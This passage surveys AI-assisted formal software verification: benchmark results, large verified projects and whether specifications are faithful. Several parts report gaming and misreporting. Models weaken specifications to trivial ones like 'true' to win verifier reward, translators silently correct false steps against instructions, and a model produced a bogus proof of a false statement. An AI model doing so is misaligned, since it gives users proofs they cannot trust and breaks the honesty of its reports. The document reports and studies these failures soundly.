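No single model achieved the rate in the right-hand column, which people often quote as the success rate. A user could achieve it by running all nine models and keeping whatever passed.

Bursuc and colleagues suggest several reasons for the differences between Dafny, Verus and Lean. Verus programs use machine integers, so a proof has to rule out overflow, while Dafny's integers have no size limit. Models had learned Lean mainly from mathematics, and they saw the state of the proof only five times, while people writing Lean proofs check it constantly. About a quarter of the Lean tasks used a new feature for Hoare-style specifications, and the nine models together solved only 7.6 percent of them.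 Without those tasks, the combined success rate on Lean would have been about 33 percent.

Because many specifications were translations, the three sets of tasks were not equally hard to begin with. *AlgoVeri* avoids this problem by specifying 77 classical algorithms identically in all three languages. On this benchmark, Gemini 3 Flash solved 40.3 percent of the Dafny tasks. *AlgoVeri* credits Dafny's high-level abstractions and SMT solver with making the work easier.

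Adding a plain-language description did not help. On 157 Dafny tasks, the nine models' combined success rate was 87.3 percent without descriptions and 86.6 percent with them. The models could usually write an implementation, and most of the difficulty was in the proof.

### When the model only has to supply the proof

Some benchmarks give the model both the specification and the code. DafnyBench removes the invariants and assertions from 782 verified Dafny programs, and the model must restore them. The best score was 68 percent in June 2024. Bursuc and colleagues reported 89 percent for Claude Opus 4.1, and AxDafny later reached 92.7 percent with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

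VeriContest, the benchmark that Xie and colleagues built, is harder. It contains 1,006 problems from the programming-contest sites LeetCode and Codeforces, each with a specification, a Rust solution and a Verus proof. The proofs have a median length of 94 lines, and the longest has 1,769. Xie and colleagues tested each skill separately, with one attempt per problem. GPT-5.5 had the highest scores:

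| Task | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|
| Write code from a description | 97.51% |
| Write a specification from a description | 57.16% |
| Prove given code against a given specification | 13.82% |
| Do all three from a description | 6.76% |

Xie and colleagues concluded that proofs were the main bottleneck, but this changed within months. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that their company, Asymptotic, had built to translate Rust programs and their specifications into Lean. The 1,007 problems then in the benchmark yielded 1,325 theorems. In October 2026, they reported that agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had proved all of them. This took about 35 hours and cost $1,792, with a median of 3.4 minutes and $1.20 per proof.

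One of the programs reverses the digits of an integer. Its loop repeatedly moves the last digit of one number, `cur`, to the end of another, `res`. For 123, the pair goes from (123, 0) to (12, 3), (1, 32) and finally (0, 321). The agent proved the loop correct with an invariant that has two parts:

- Neither number is negative.
- Completing the reversal from the current pair gives the answer that the specification requires.

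Each of the four pairs leads to 321, and when `cur` reaches 0, `res` is the answer. The agent needed about two minutes and 150 lines of Lean. It was not shown the benchmark's own Verus proof, which uses nearly the same invariant. But that proof had been public since May 2026, so it might have been in the model's training data.

Much of the improvement came from feedback. The agents could run Lean as often as they liked and submit each proof up to 40 times, whereas Xie and colleagues' main results allow only one attempt. The models had also improved. Serbanuta and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 the original Verus task for the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs. Without the extra tools, it proved 18 on the first attempt and 49 within ten. In a smaller test on ten of the Lean theorems, the older Claude Haiku 4.5 proved none, while Haiku 5.5 proved all ten at every setting except the lowest.

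These results also show that Lean is no longer an obstacle for the best models. Serbanuta and colleagues had translated 47 of the 50 Verus problems into Lean, and their agents had proved all 65 of the resulting theorems.

A perfect score on VeriContest partly reflects how Xie and colleagues chose the problems. They discarded any problem that an agent and a human expert could not verify in about 40 minutes, so every remaining problem had a known proof. AEGIS, a benchmark by Ganguly and colleagues, also uses contest problems and Rust programs translated into Lean, but a language model wrote the statements to prove, and nobody knew beforehand whether they were provable. EasyProver, running Anthropic's Fable 5, proved 1,054 of 2,000 statements given 30 minutes for each, and some of the unproved statements may be false. It proved 84.1 percent of the statements about edge cases but only 31.0 percent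 of the explicit contracts.

EasyProver settled every task in two older benchmarks, the 77 in AlgoVeri and the 189 in *VERINA* (Ye and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI's o3 had originally proved 4.9 percent of the VERINA tasks. Settling a task can mean showing that the supplied code does not meet the supplied specification, so a score of 100 percent does not mean that all 189 programs are correct. An earlier system from the company Harmonic settled 183 VERINA tasks but proved only 160 of them.

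### When the model also writes the code

Scores are lower when the model has to write both the program and the proof, though they have risen quickly. On the VERINA tasks in Lean, the nine models that Bursuc and colleagues tested solved a combined 25.4 percent. *P³* (2026), which plans the program and its proof together, solved 74.6 percent with Claude Opus 4.7, compared with 68.8 percent for the same model without the planning. On AlgoVeri, *P³* solved 48.1 percent.

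Breen and colleagues translated 250 contest problems into Dafny and gave GPT-5.5 each problem's description and specification. The model solved 11.6 percent of the problems in a single attempt. AxDafny's repair loop raised this to 56.4 percent, solving 75 percent of the easy problems, 52 percent of the medium ones and 28 percent of the hard ones.

They then compiled the verified programs for the easy and medium problems into Python and ran the contests' original tests:

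| Difficulty | Verified | Passed the tests | Too slow | Too much memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75 | 32 | 39 | 4 |
| Medium | 52 | 6 | 44 | 2 |

None of the 127 programs gave a wrong answer, as one would expect if the specifications are right, but 89 used too much time or memory. The specifications set no limit on either, so the loop accepted slow programs that were easy to prove. Dafny's translation to Python also adds some delay. *P³* reports the same effect on VERINA and AlgoVeri, where agents sometimes met the specification with exponential-time algorithms.

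CLEVER is a set of 161 short problems in Lean, each described in ordinary language. The model writes its own specification without seeing the benchmark's reference specification, then has to prove that the two are equivalent. It also has to write a program and prove that it satisfies the reference specification. In the first tests, the best systems completed only one problem.

*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) tested three coding agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.6, on the CLEVER benchmark. The best result by CLEVER's own criterion was 59 of 161 problems. The main obstacle was the benchmark's reference specifications, 80 of which were faulty, as CLEVER's creators agreed. The agents completed up to 96.2 percent of the problems whose material was sound.

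In CLEVER, a sound reference can reveal a mistake in the model's specification, but a user who has only a description has no such reference. Qian, Dong and colleagues (2026) simulate this situation in *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* with 400 problems in C, Java, Rust and Python. The model must verify its code against its own specification, which the benchmark then compares with a hidden list of requirements. The researchers found that model-written specifications remain a major bottleneck.

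Most of these tasks involve a single function. *Vero* tests agents on whole projects, where the proofs for different functions depend on one another. The best agent, which ran GPT-5.5, completed 27 of 43 projects. It proved 87.3 percent of the individual specifications, but a project counted only if the agent proved every specification in it. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports proofs of security properties for the compiled code of 123 existing open-source libraries.

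## Large programs verified by AI

Real libraries are far longer than most benchmark tasks, and few have a specification. Most developers wrote them without proofs in mind. In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem got around the missing specifications by using crash tests, which many libraries already had.

### From crash tests to theorems

Fuzzing means running a program on vast numbers of random inputs to see whether any crash it. Google's OSS-Fuzz project does this continuously for open-source libraries. Each library has one or more entry points, short programs that take a string of bytes and pass it to part of the library, such as a parser. Whoever writes the test doesn't need to know what the parser should return, because the test fails only if the program crashes, misuses memory or violates an assertion, a condition that a programmer wrote into the code.

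A fuzz test therefore contains a simple postcondition, but checks it on only some inputs. Anthropic and Theorem extended it to all inputs up to a certain size:

```
for every input x smaller than 64 MB,
running the compiled program on x ends in a normal exit
```

The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so no fuzzer could try them all. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved this kind of theorem for 239 entry points in 123 libraries. The work took a few weeks, and Rocq's kernel checked the proofs.

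The theorems are about machine code for RISC-V, an open processor design, so compiler bugs can't undermine them the way they could undermine a proof about source code. Another advantage, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), is that nobody has to rewrite an existing library in a language designed for verification.

The proofs total about 180 million lines of Rocq. OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. Experts who verified the seL4 operating-system kernel by hand needed more than 20 lines of proof for each line of C, according to the project's own retrospective, cited in Langley (2026), *We have proof automation now*.

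A line of C usually compiles to several instructions, so Claude's proofs are much longer for the same amount of source code. The programs were also static binaries, which contain a copy of every outside routine they use, so a proof has to deal with those routines as well as the library. Models also have little reason to keep a proof short because, as Langley points out, once the statement is right, it matters only that a proof exists. Langley allows two exceptions: people may have to adapt a proof when the code changes, and a very complicated proof can use up the checker's memory.

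Trying to prove that a program never crashes also reveals inputs that crash it. Claude found and patched hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML. Where a library needed a patch, the theorem applies only to the patched version, not the one people had installed. Anthropic is publishing the proofs for programs that needed no changes, along with the specifications of those it could not prove. The figure of 239 entry points counts only successes, so it doesn't give a success rate.

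### The limits of a no-crash theorem

The theorem does not constrain what the program returns. A JSON parser that ignored its input and returned nothing would satisfy it. Assertions can constrain some results, but only where a programmer has written them. The theorem also covers only what an entry point does, so a function that no fuzz test calls could still crash.

The machine model is also limited to a single thread, a fixed amount of memory and a simplified version of Linux. Many real programs run several threads and load shared libraries while running. OpenNET lists both among the remaining risks, along with faulty hardware.

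Most desktop computers and servers don't use RISC-V processors either. Compiling the same C code for x86 produces a different program, which the RISC-V proof does not cover. The x86 instruction set is also harder to model than RISC-V. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents what the two companies believe is the first published proof covering a Linux process that runs a 64-bit x86 program from start to finish. The companies used frontier models guided by human experts.

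Anthropic's study also included two results about what a program computes. In one, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a common compression format, meets RFC 1950, which defines the format. Cryptography also has published standards, and Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes engineers and AI agents using Lean to prove that new Rust code implements them.

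The other result was an interpreter for part of the Python language, written in Rust and verified with Verus. Specifying it was a problem because Python has no precise written definition. In practice, the language is defined by what CPython, the standard interpreter, does. The researchers therefore compared the new interpreter with CPython on more than 1.7 million random programs. The two agreed on 99.95 percent, and the disagreements, about 850, were all on known edge cases.

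In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 copy CPython's existing C functions into Lean line by line, test each copy against the real Python on tens of thousands of inputs, and then prove theorems about the copy. By November 2026 a second agent had accepted 4,071 functions, and the work had produced 418 bug reports. About 55 of the bugs can crash the interpreter or corrupt memory from ordinary Python code. But the theorems are about the Lean copies, and only tests check that the copies match CPython, so a theorem may not hold for CPython if the copy behaves differently on an untested input.

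### Getting the original data back

lean-zip is an implementation of zlib in Lean. AI agents wrote the code and the proofs with little human direction. Its main theorem says that decompression undoes compression:

```
decompress (compress x) = x    for every x
```

This is a much stronger statement than the absence of crashes, since a single wrong byte would violate it. It doesn't describe the compression method, so a reader can understand it without knowing how zlib works. On its own, though, a "compressor" that returned every file unchanged would satisfy it. It also doesn't require that other zlib programs can read the compressed files, which is the purpose of a proof against RFC 1950. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that fuzzing later found problems outside the proofs, including a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting code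 that Lean programs need to run.

### Using the old program as the specification

When the task is to translate a program, the original can serve as the specification. Theorem's *lf-lean* applies this idea to *Logical Foundations*, an interactive textbook written in Rocq. Models had to translate its 1,276 statements into Lean and prove each translation equivalent to the original. People wrote a tool, rocq-dove, that generates the required equivalence theorem from any piece of Rocq source, so they didn't have to specify each translation separately.

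To compare programs in two languages, the tool compiles the Lean translation back into Rocq. Two data types count as equivalent if there is a function in each direction and the two functions undo each other. Two values are equivalent if the first of these functions turns one into the other.

This definition does not work for theorem statements. Any two true statements would count as equivalent, because one can map a proof of either to a proof of the other. If the compiler was correct, "1 = 1" would be a valid translation of "my compiler is correct". The tool therefore also requires the parts of the two statements to correspond.

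Over 90 percent of the statements depend on earlier ones, and some have as many as 61 dependencies. Models that tried to translate a statement and everything it depends on at once never succeeded when it had more than nine dependencies. Theorem instead gave them the finished translations of the earlier statements, so that each attempt had only one new piece to translate and prove. The models then completed 1,237 statements, or 97 percent, without human help. Of the other 39, six were very hard and blocked the remaining 33. A person solved those six in about 15 hours, and the models then finished the rest.

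The proofs are about 215,000 lines long, for 6,000 lines of Rocq statements and 25,000 lines of Lean. Theorem estimates that people would have needed 2.75 years of work, and that the speedup was 350 times. However, the 15 hours of human effort don't include building rocq-dove, which a team would have to rebuild for another pair of languages. The textbook is also much tidier than commercial software, although its long chains of dependencies are a realistic difficulty that single-function benchmarks lack.

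### An interpreter built without human help

In lf-lean, people decided what a correct translation was. In *Trustworthy Software Project Generation*, Fang and Xiong (2026) let an agent define correctness. They gave a system running Claude Opus 4.7 the official descriptions of 47 RISC-V instructions and asked for an interpreter, a program that carries out those instructions in software. The agent wrote the specification, the code and the proof in Rocq within 30 minutes, using about 21 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write.

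For each instruction, the agent specified what should change and what should stay the same. For instance, the instruction JALR jumps to an address held in a register and saves a return address in a register, which can be the same one. Suppose the program is at address 100, register 1 holds 200, and JALR uses register 1 for both. It should jump to 200 and leave 104 in the register. An interpreter that saved the return address first would overwrite the 200 and jump to 104. The specification rules out this mistake because it defines the destination by the register's value before the instruction runs. It also requires memory and all the other registers to stay the same.

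A tool then converted the Rocq functions into 2,848 lines of C++, and the agent added 88 unverified lines for input and output. Fang and Xiong assume the conversion preserves the program's behaviour. Rocq's integers have no size limit, while the C++ version stores them in 64 bits, so the proofs alone don't rule out overflow. The finished program passed 265 tests and ran on 98.2 million fuzzing inputs without crashing or hanging.

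Nobody reviewed the specification during the run. If the agent misread the manual, it could have put the same mistake into both the code and the theorem, and the proof would still have succeeded. The 265 tests might not reveal the mistake either, since a language model wrote them too. Fuzzing checked only for crashes and hangs.

Fang and Xiong repeated the task with Dafny, and the agent failed to finish in 30 minutes. When Dafny's solver timed out, it gave no useful explanation, and the agent kept trying new conditions that also timed out. Rocq showed exactly which step remained unproved. Fang and Xiong conclude that proof assistants suit agents better than SMT-based verifiers. One project is weak evidence for that, and models have generally done better in Dafny on short benchmark tasks. But the explanation is plausible for larger programs, where a solver is more likely to time out.

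### Signal and Monad

Some companies have begun to verify programs whose failure would have serious consequences. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) report applying a Google DeepMind system to libsignal, the code behind the encrypted messaging app Signal. People guided an agent that wrote the specifications in Lean, and other agents found the proofs without help. The code was Signal's own, unmodified and compiled for 64-bit ARM processors.

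The theorems concern security. One property, forward secrecy, means that someone who steals the current keys still can't read earlier messages. Another, post-compromise security, means that a conversation can become secret again after such a theft. The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof. The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and definitions of machine instructions, which a sceptical reader would have to examine.

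People wrote the specification and code for Monad, a blockchain, and at first they also wrote the proofs. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes the main property, fee solvency, which means that every accepted transaction can pay its fee when it runs. To save time, Monad's computers agree on the order of transactions first and run them slightly later. When they accept a transaction from Alice, they may have only her balance from three blocks earlier, and she may have spent the money since. Monad therefore reserves up to 10 MON, its currency, in each account for fees. If a transaction still couldn't pay, the computers would stop processing the block and the chain would halt.

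In July 2025 engineers spent four weeks proving fee solvency for a mathematical model of the design. They found a bug before anyone had written the code. The design checked the reserve only for the sender of a transaction, but a transaction from Bob could trigger a program attached to Alice's account that emptied the account, leaving no money for the fee on Alice's next transaction. The corrected design checks every account whose balance has changed, except those belonging to programs.

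By January 2026, OpenAI's Codex agent could adapt the model to a new feature and prove fee solvency again almost automatically. Category Labs estimates that agents could now do more than 95 percent of the original proof.

The C++ code for the reserve check had a bug even though the model was correct. Monad runs transactions in parallel, using provisional balances that it may have to revise. The code read a provisional balance without recording that its result depended on that balance, so it did not repeat the check when the balance changed. The bug crashed one computer on Monad's test network. The engineers fixed it before the public launch and later proved the C++ function equivalent to the model.

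Category Labs used this bug to compare ways of working with a model. Claude Opus 4.8 missed it in repeated reviews of the faulty code. It produced a bogus proof when given the formal specification and asked to sketch one, but found the bug when asked for a counterexample to the same specification. This is a single case, but the company now asks agents for counterexamples before proofs, because agents can spend days trying to prove a false statement.

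Proving another C++ function exposed a subtler bug, in which the function read past the end of one 32-byte array into the next. C++ doesn't define what happens in this case, even though the arrays are adjacent in memory, and it lets the compiler assume that no program does this. In a small example of the same kind, a compiled program replaced a stored 123 with 0 and then still returned 123. Claude had missed this bug too, even when Category Labs asked it specifically about undefined behaviour.

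Much of Monad remains unproved. The part that accepts transactions is written in Rust and has no proof yet, and the fee-solvency theorem assumes seven properties of the engine that runs transactions.

### Could proofs make development faster?

| Project | Specification | Code | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 123 libraries | Existing fuzz tests, converted automatically | Library developers, with patches by Claude | Claude |
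| lean-zip | Agents, with some human direction | Agents | Agents |
| lf-lean | A tool that people wrote | Models, apart from six statements | Models, apart from six statements |
| RISC-V interpreter | Agent, from the official manual | Agent | Agent |
| libsignal | Agent, with human guidance | Signal's developers | Agents |
| Monad's reserve check | Engineers | Engineers | Engineers at first, agents increasingly since |

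Leo de Moura, who created Lean, argues that proofs, which have traditionally slowed software development, could speed it up when AI writes the code. Models produce code faster than people can read it, so human review increasingly limits how fast software can be developed. If a checked proof can replace a review of the code, people need to read only the specification.

Theorem takes a similar argument further. For tasks that should leave a program's behaviour unchanged, such as translation and optimisation, people can approve one specification generator and then use it on any amount of code. The company also suggests that many new features are largely rearrangements of existing ones. This suggestion is less convincing, because no old program specifies the part that is new.

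Proofs can also make it safer to change a design. Work on the Monad proofs led to a new version of the reserve system that would reject fewer transactions and needs less than half as many lines of definitions and proofs. Category Labs has not adopted it, partly because the idea came after the security audits for the launch.

The evidence for faster development is still indirect. Lean (2026), the proof assistant's own site, reports that Ilya Sergey verified a safety checker for the programming language Move in 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. Claude repaired proofs and handled routine cases, but Sergey had to supply new proof strategies. Like the figure of 350 for lf-lean, this compares AI-assisted proofs with an estimate for proofs by hand. De Moura's argument needs a comparison between AI-written software with proofs and the same software without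 them, which none of these projects made.

Such a comparison would have to count the time agents spend on proofs, which at Category Labs is often days, and the work of repairing the proofs whenever the code changes. The argument is strongest for programs whose code changes often but whose purpose doesn't, such as a compression library, because people can reuse the specification each time. For other programs, someone has to decide what each new version should do. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), of the verification firm Runtime Verification, write in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has already moved to specifications and models because proofs have become easier to produce.

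## Whether the specification says what was wanted

Most specifications begin as a request in ordinary language, which someone then translates into logic. A verifier checks the program only against the translation, so if the translation is wrong, the proof can be useless to the person who asked for the program.

Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, show how this can happen in a simple search problem. The program has to find the first position of a number k in a sorted array, counting from 0, and return −1 if k isn't there. A faithful specification allows exactly the inputs that the request allows, and accepts exactly the right answers. These four do not:

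| Mistake | Specification | Where it goes wrong | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precondition too narrow | Requires each item to be larger than the last | Excludes the valid array [10,20,20,20,30] | A wrong program can pass |
| Precondition too wide | Doesn't require the array to be sorted | Allows the invalid array [3,2,3] | A correct program can fail |
| Postcondition too strong | Requires the result to be a position of k | Rejects −1 when k is absent | A correct program can fail |
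| Postcondition too weak | Accepts any position of k | Accepts position 3 for the first 20 in [10,20,20,20,30] | A wrong program can pass |

When a correct program fails, somebody will probably investigate and find the mistake. When a wrong program passes, nothing prompts anyone to look.

A specification can also omit a requirement. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that should return a shortest list from a collection. The model's specification required the result to have the right length but didn't require it to come from the collection. Given the lists [1,2] and [3], it would accept [9]. The verified program may always return a list from the collection, but the proof doesn't guarantee this, and a later rewrite could break it and still pass verification.

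Finally, a proof may be about a model that does not behave like the program itself.

### When nothing satisfies the precondition

A precondition that no input satisfies is the extreme case of one that is too narrow. Suppose a programmer wants to require a non-empty array in strictly increasing order, and writes:

```
requires 0 < n
requires forall i, j :: 0 <= i <= j < n ==> a[i] < a[j]
```

When i and j are both 0, the second line requires a[0] to be smaller than itself, so no array meets both conditions. The verifier has to show that the postcondition holds for every allowed input. Since there are no allowed inputs, this is vacuously true, and the verifier will accept any program with any postcondition.

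Verified code that calls the function would expose the mistake, because the verifier would require a proof that the precondition holds before the call. Ordinary code can call the function without that proof.

Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, found a model that made a false claim provable in this way. They began with a correct step from a solution to a mathematics problem: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. They changed 45 to 51 and gave the false step to Kimina, a model trained to translate mathematics into Lean. Tolmach and Klaus print the translation:

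```
theorem step (x : ℕ) (h : 3^x = 5) : 3^(x+2) = 51
```

The symbol ℕ makes x a natural number. The natural powers of 3 are 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, so 3^x is never 5 and the hypothesis h is impossible. From h, Lean would accept a proof that 3^(x+2) is 51, 45 or 0. If x were a real number, as the original step requires, x ≈ 1.465 would satisfy the hypothesis and make the conclusion false. Kimina did make x a real number when it translated the correct step.

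To measure how often this happens, Cornish and colleagues took 12,784 steps from solutions that human experts had marked as free of errors. They had GPT-5.2 alter each step to make it false, then asked eight models to translate both versions. An automated prover tried to prove or refute each translation. If it proved the translation of an altered step, the translating model had silently corrected the error, except for the roughly 2 percent of alterations that left the step true.

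All four models trained specifically for translation often corrected false steps. Goedel, the best of them at translating correct steps, was also the most prone to this. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did it much less. The test can miss other errors, since a model that translated every true step as 0 = 0 and every false one as 0 = 1 would get a perfect score.

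### Specifications that models write for programs

Agarwal and colleagues tested whether models could write Verus specifications for 581 problems from the contest site Codeforces. They compiled each specification into a check that could run on particular inputs and outputs. The average problem came with 80 valid inputs, 21 invalid ones, 78 correct answers and 55 wrong ones, and a specification had to classify them all correctly. Many of the difficult cases came from contestants who had tried to break one another's programs.

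With a budget of $2.50 and 75 minutes per problem, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 77.8 percent of the problems, GPT-5.3 Codex on 57.8 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1 percent. Three open-weight models succeeded on 21.5 to 25.5 percent, partly because many of their specifications didn't compile. Without the invalid inputs and wrong answers, GPT-5.3 Codex would have scored 76.6 percent instead of 57.8 percent.

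Models could often write a program that they couldn't specify. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems for which GPT-5.3 Codex had written a wrong specification. All of the problems had a single right answer for each input, and the model solved 153 of them in Python.

Wang and colleagues studied specifications that had already helped a program through verification. They collected 13,716 Verus files that models had written for 762 tasks, and applied three checks to the files that Verus accepted. One looked for impossible preconditions and for postconditions that are always true. Another used correct and incorrect examples. The last compared the model's precondition P and postcondition Q with a reference precondition P₀ and postcondition Q₀:

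```
P₀ ⇒ P  and  Q ⇒ Q₀    the model's specification promises at least as much
P ⇒ P₀  and  Q₀ ⇒ Q    the model's specification promises no more
```

Only 42.3 percent of the accepted files passed all three checks. The examples alone ruled out 23.6 percent. Of the files that passed the examples, Verus could prove only 63.2 percent equivalent to the reference, so a specification can pass the examples and still differ from the intended one.

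However, the 42.3 percent figure probably understates how many specifications were good. Verus may fail to prove an implication that is true. In 84.1 percent of the files that failed the comparison, Verus could not rule out that the model's specification guaranteed more than the reference, and a specification that guarantees more may be better. Wang and colleagues selected 61 reference specifications for review and found probable defects in 36. When they added a missing guarantee to one of them, 10 of the 11 files that had failed against it became equivalent.

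### Why the results on CLEVER are so much better

Sosso and colleagues found far higher success rates on CLEVER, the benchmark of short Lean problems. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote valid specifications for 97.5 percent of the problems in a single run with some guidance, and for 98.8 percent over all its runs. Its success rate on the Codeforces problems was 51.1 percent.

Part of the difference comes from the tasks. CLEVER's problems are adapted from short Python exercises, while contest problems have many conditions on their inputs. Agarwal and colleagues tested whether specifications rejected inputs that violated those conditions.

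The two studies also define success differently. Sosso and colleagues counted a specification as valid if it was a defensible reading of the description, even if it differed from the reference. This was reasonable because half of the references were faulty. Descriptions often allow more than one reading even when the reference is sound. Over two runs on the 80 problems with sound references, Claude wrote valid specifications for 77 but proved only 61 equivalent to the reference.

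Finally, the agents judged whether their own specifications were valid, although the researchers inspected Claude's work. Such judgments can be too lenient. When GPT-5.3 Codex assessed 191 of its own specifications that tests had shown to be wrong, it approved 49. The agents working on CLEVER had a better basis for judgment because they had to try to prove their specifications equivalent to the references, and a failed attempt can show where two specifications differ. The high rate is therefore plausible for short functions, but weak evidence about programs with many special cases.

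### How often translations into Lean are faithful

*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) tested a GPT-5.2 agent on translating 400 statements from graduate mathematics textbooks into Lean, with access to search and the compiler's error messages. Of its translations, 89.5 percent compiled, but only 60.5 percent both compiled and were judged faithful by separate calls to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a revised version of the study, with 227 statements, the figures were 87.2 and 57.7 percent. People reviewed the 67 translations in that version that compiled but were not judged faithful, and confirmed that 54 were wrong.

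Some errors come from Lean's conventions. According to one textbook, a non-empty set of real n × n matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The statement is intended for invertible matrices, but Lean's mathematics library defines an inverse for every square matrix, using the zero matrix when no true inverse exists. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets the translated conditions but does not contain the identity.

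Newer models do much better. With one attempt at each statement and no tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced translations that compiled 94.3 and 96.0 percent of the time, and the judge, GPT-5.2, accepted 83.3 percent from each. A review by two other model calls attributed most of the rejections to the judge's mistakes or flawed textbook statements, and found only 1 translation error among 25 rejections for GPT-6 Astra and 3 among 29 for Opus 5.5.

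A judge's rejections become less reliable as the translating models improve. Suppose a judge rejects 10 percent of faithful translations and accepts 10 percent of unfaithful ones. If 30 percent of the translations are unfaithful, 79 percent of the rejections are correct. If only 1 percent are unfaithful, that share falls to 8 percent. Zhang and colleagues did not review the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted from the newer models, so the true error rate of those models is unknown. Both models may also have seen the textbooks in training.

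### Models of the wrong system

SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA+* describes SysMoBench, a benchmark that tests whether language models can write faithful TLA+ models of existing software. TLA+ is a language for describing systems whose parts run at the same time. The benchmark supplies the source code of eleven systems and checks whether each TLA+ model has valid syntax, runs, behaves like the real system, and has the required properties.

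To test behaviour, the researchers recorded the real system running and split the record into single steps, each with the state before, the action and the state after. They checked whether the TLA+ model allowed each step. Language models scored near 100 percent on syntax but averaged about 46 percent on behaviour and 41 percent on the required properties.

The models tended to reproduce textbook designs. When the researchers asked Claude to model etcd's version of Raft, a method by which computers agree on a shared record, it produced something close to the specification in the original Raft paper. For ZooKeeper, another system in which servers elect a leader, Claude Sonnet made two mistakes:

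- ZooKeeper keeps only the latest vote from each server. Sonnet's model kept the old votes as well, so it could count votes that the real system had discarded.
- A ZooKeeper server in election round 1 that receives a message from round 2 moves to round 2 and processes the message. In Sonnet's model, the server could not process it.

A proof about this model could fail because of a situation that never occurs in ZooKeeper, or succeed without covering something that happens in every election.

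These low scores apply to language models working without an agent's tools. A SIGOPS article reports that coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex are already good at this task, and that Specula, a specialised agent developed by the team that wrote the article, gets full marks for behaviour and required properties. The benchmark could not assess one action because it never occurred in the recordings, which cover only the code that happened to run. The range of systems is also narrow. The blog review *SysMoBench* (2026) notes that five of the seven distributed systems are variations on agreement or leader election.

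### How the search for a proof can weaken the statement

If a model chooses both the specification and the program, and its reward depends only on whether the verifier accepts them, it does best by choosing something easy to prove. For a sorting program, the postcondition `true` earns the same reward as a complete specification and takes no work to prove. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification, warn that such an agent has an incentive to weaken a statement instead of finding the bug that makes it false.

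Selection can have this effect even if the model has no such incentive. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) considers the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. In one faithful version, K is a non-empty compact set and some x in K satisfies f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K. If the translator omits the requirement that K is non-empty, the statement is false and cannot be proved. If the translator reverses the order of the quantifiers, so that for every y there is some x with f(y) ≤ f(x), the statement is trivial because x can be y. A system that keeps whatever it can prove will discard the false version and keep the trivial one.

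When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the compiler's error messages but no other tools, the number of its Lean translations that compiled rose from 54 to 203 out of 227. Among those that compiled, the number that the judges accepted as having the right meaning rose from 45 to 127, and the number they rejected rose from 9 to 76.

*LeanSide* (2026) reports a similar effect in a system that translates students' proofs into Lean to find mistakes in them. Experts judged that it had mistranslated 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases a student had made a small mistake, such as leaving out a transpose so that the sizes of two matrices did not match. The incorrect step did not compile in Lean, so the system corrected it, despite instructions to preserve the student's meaning.

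Most vericoding benchmarks supply the specification in advance, so a model cannot weaken it. When a model has to write the specification itself, its reward should depend on more than the proof, such as whether the specification rejects wrong answers.

### Is faithful translation impossible?

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that faithful translation from natural language into logic is harder than the halting problem, and indeed harder than any problem in a standard hierarchy of undecidable problems.

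Their main example is an imaginary textbook that lists polynomials with whole-number coefficients. For one polynomial p, the textbook's author defines N as the least natural number n for which p(n, x₁, …, x_k) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. The author then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and notes that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

The algebra is trivial, but N may not exist. If p is x₁ + x₂ − n, then x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 is a solution for every n, so N does not exist. Lean still accepts a translation that uses its library's function for the least element of a set, because this function returns 0 when the set is empty. In the translation, N is 0 and r is 1, and the proof succeeds.

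Bastounis and colleagues prove that, when k is at least 9, no algorithm can decide for every such polynomial whether N exists, even with an oracle for the halting problem. The proof uses a well-known result that, for any program, one can construct a polynomial whose equation has a solution for a given n exactly when the program halts on input n. N then exists exactly when the program runs forever on some input. An algorithm with a halting oracle could check the inputs one by one and would eventually find such an input if there were one, but if the program halts on every input, the search would never end. More elaborate definitions lead to even harder problems.

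The theorem is sound, but the claim about translation depends on what "faithful" means. Bastounis and colleagues require a translator that always either gives a faithful translation or correctly reports that there is none, and they hold that there is none when N does not exist. A translator could instead make the textbook's assumption explicit:

```
there is an n such that
    p(n, x₁, …, x_k) = 0 has no solution,
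    the equation has a solution for every smaller n, and
    (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1, where r = 1/(n + 1)
```

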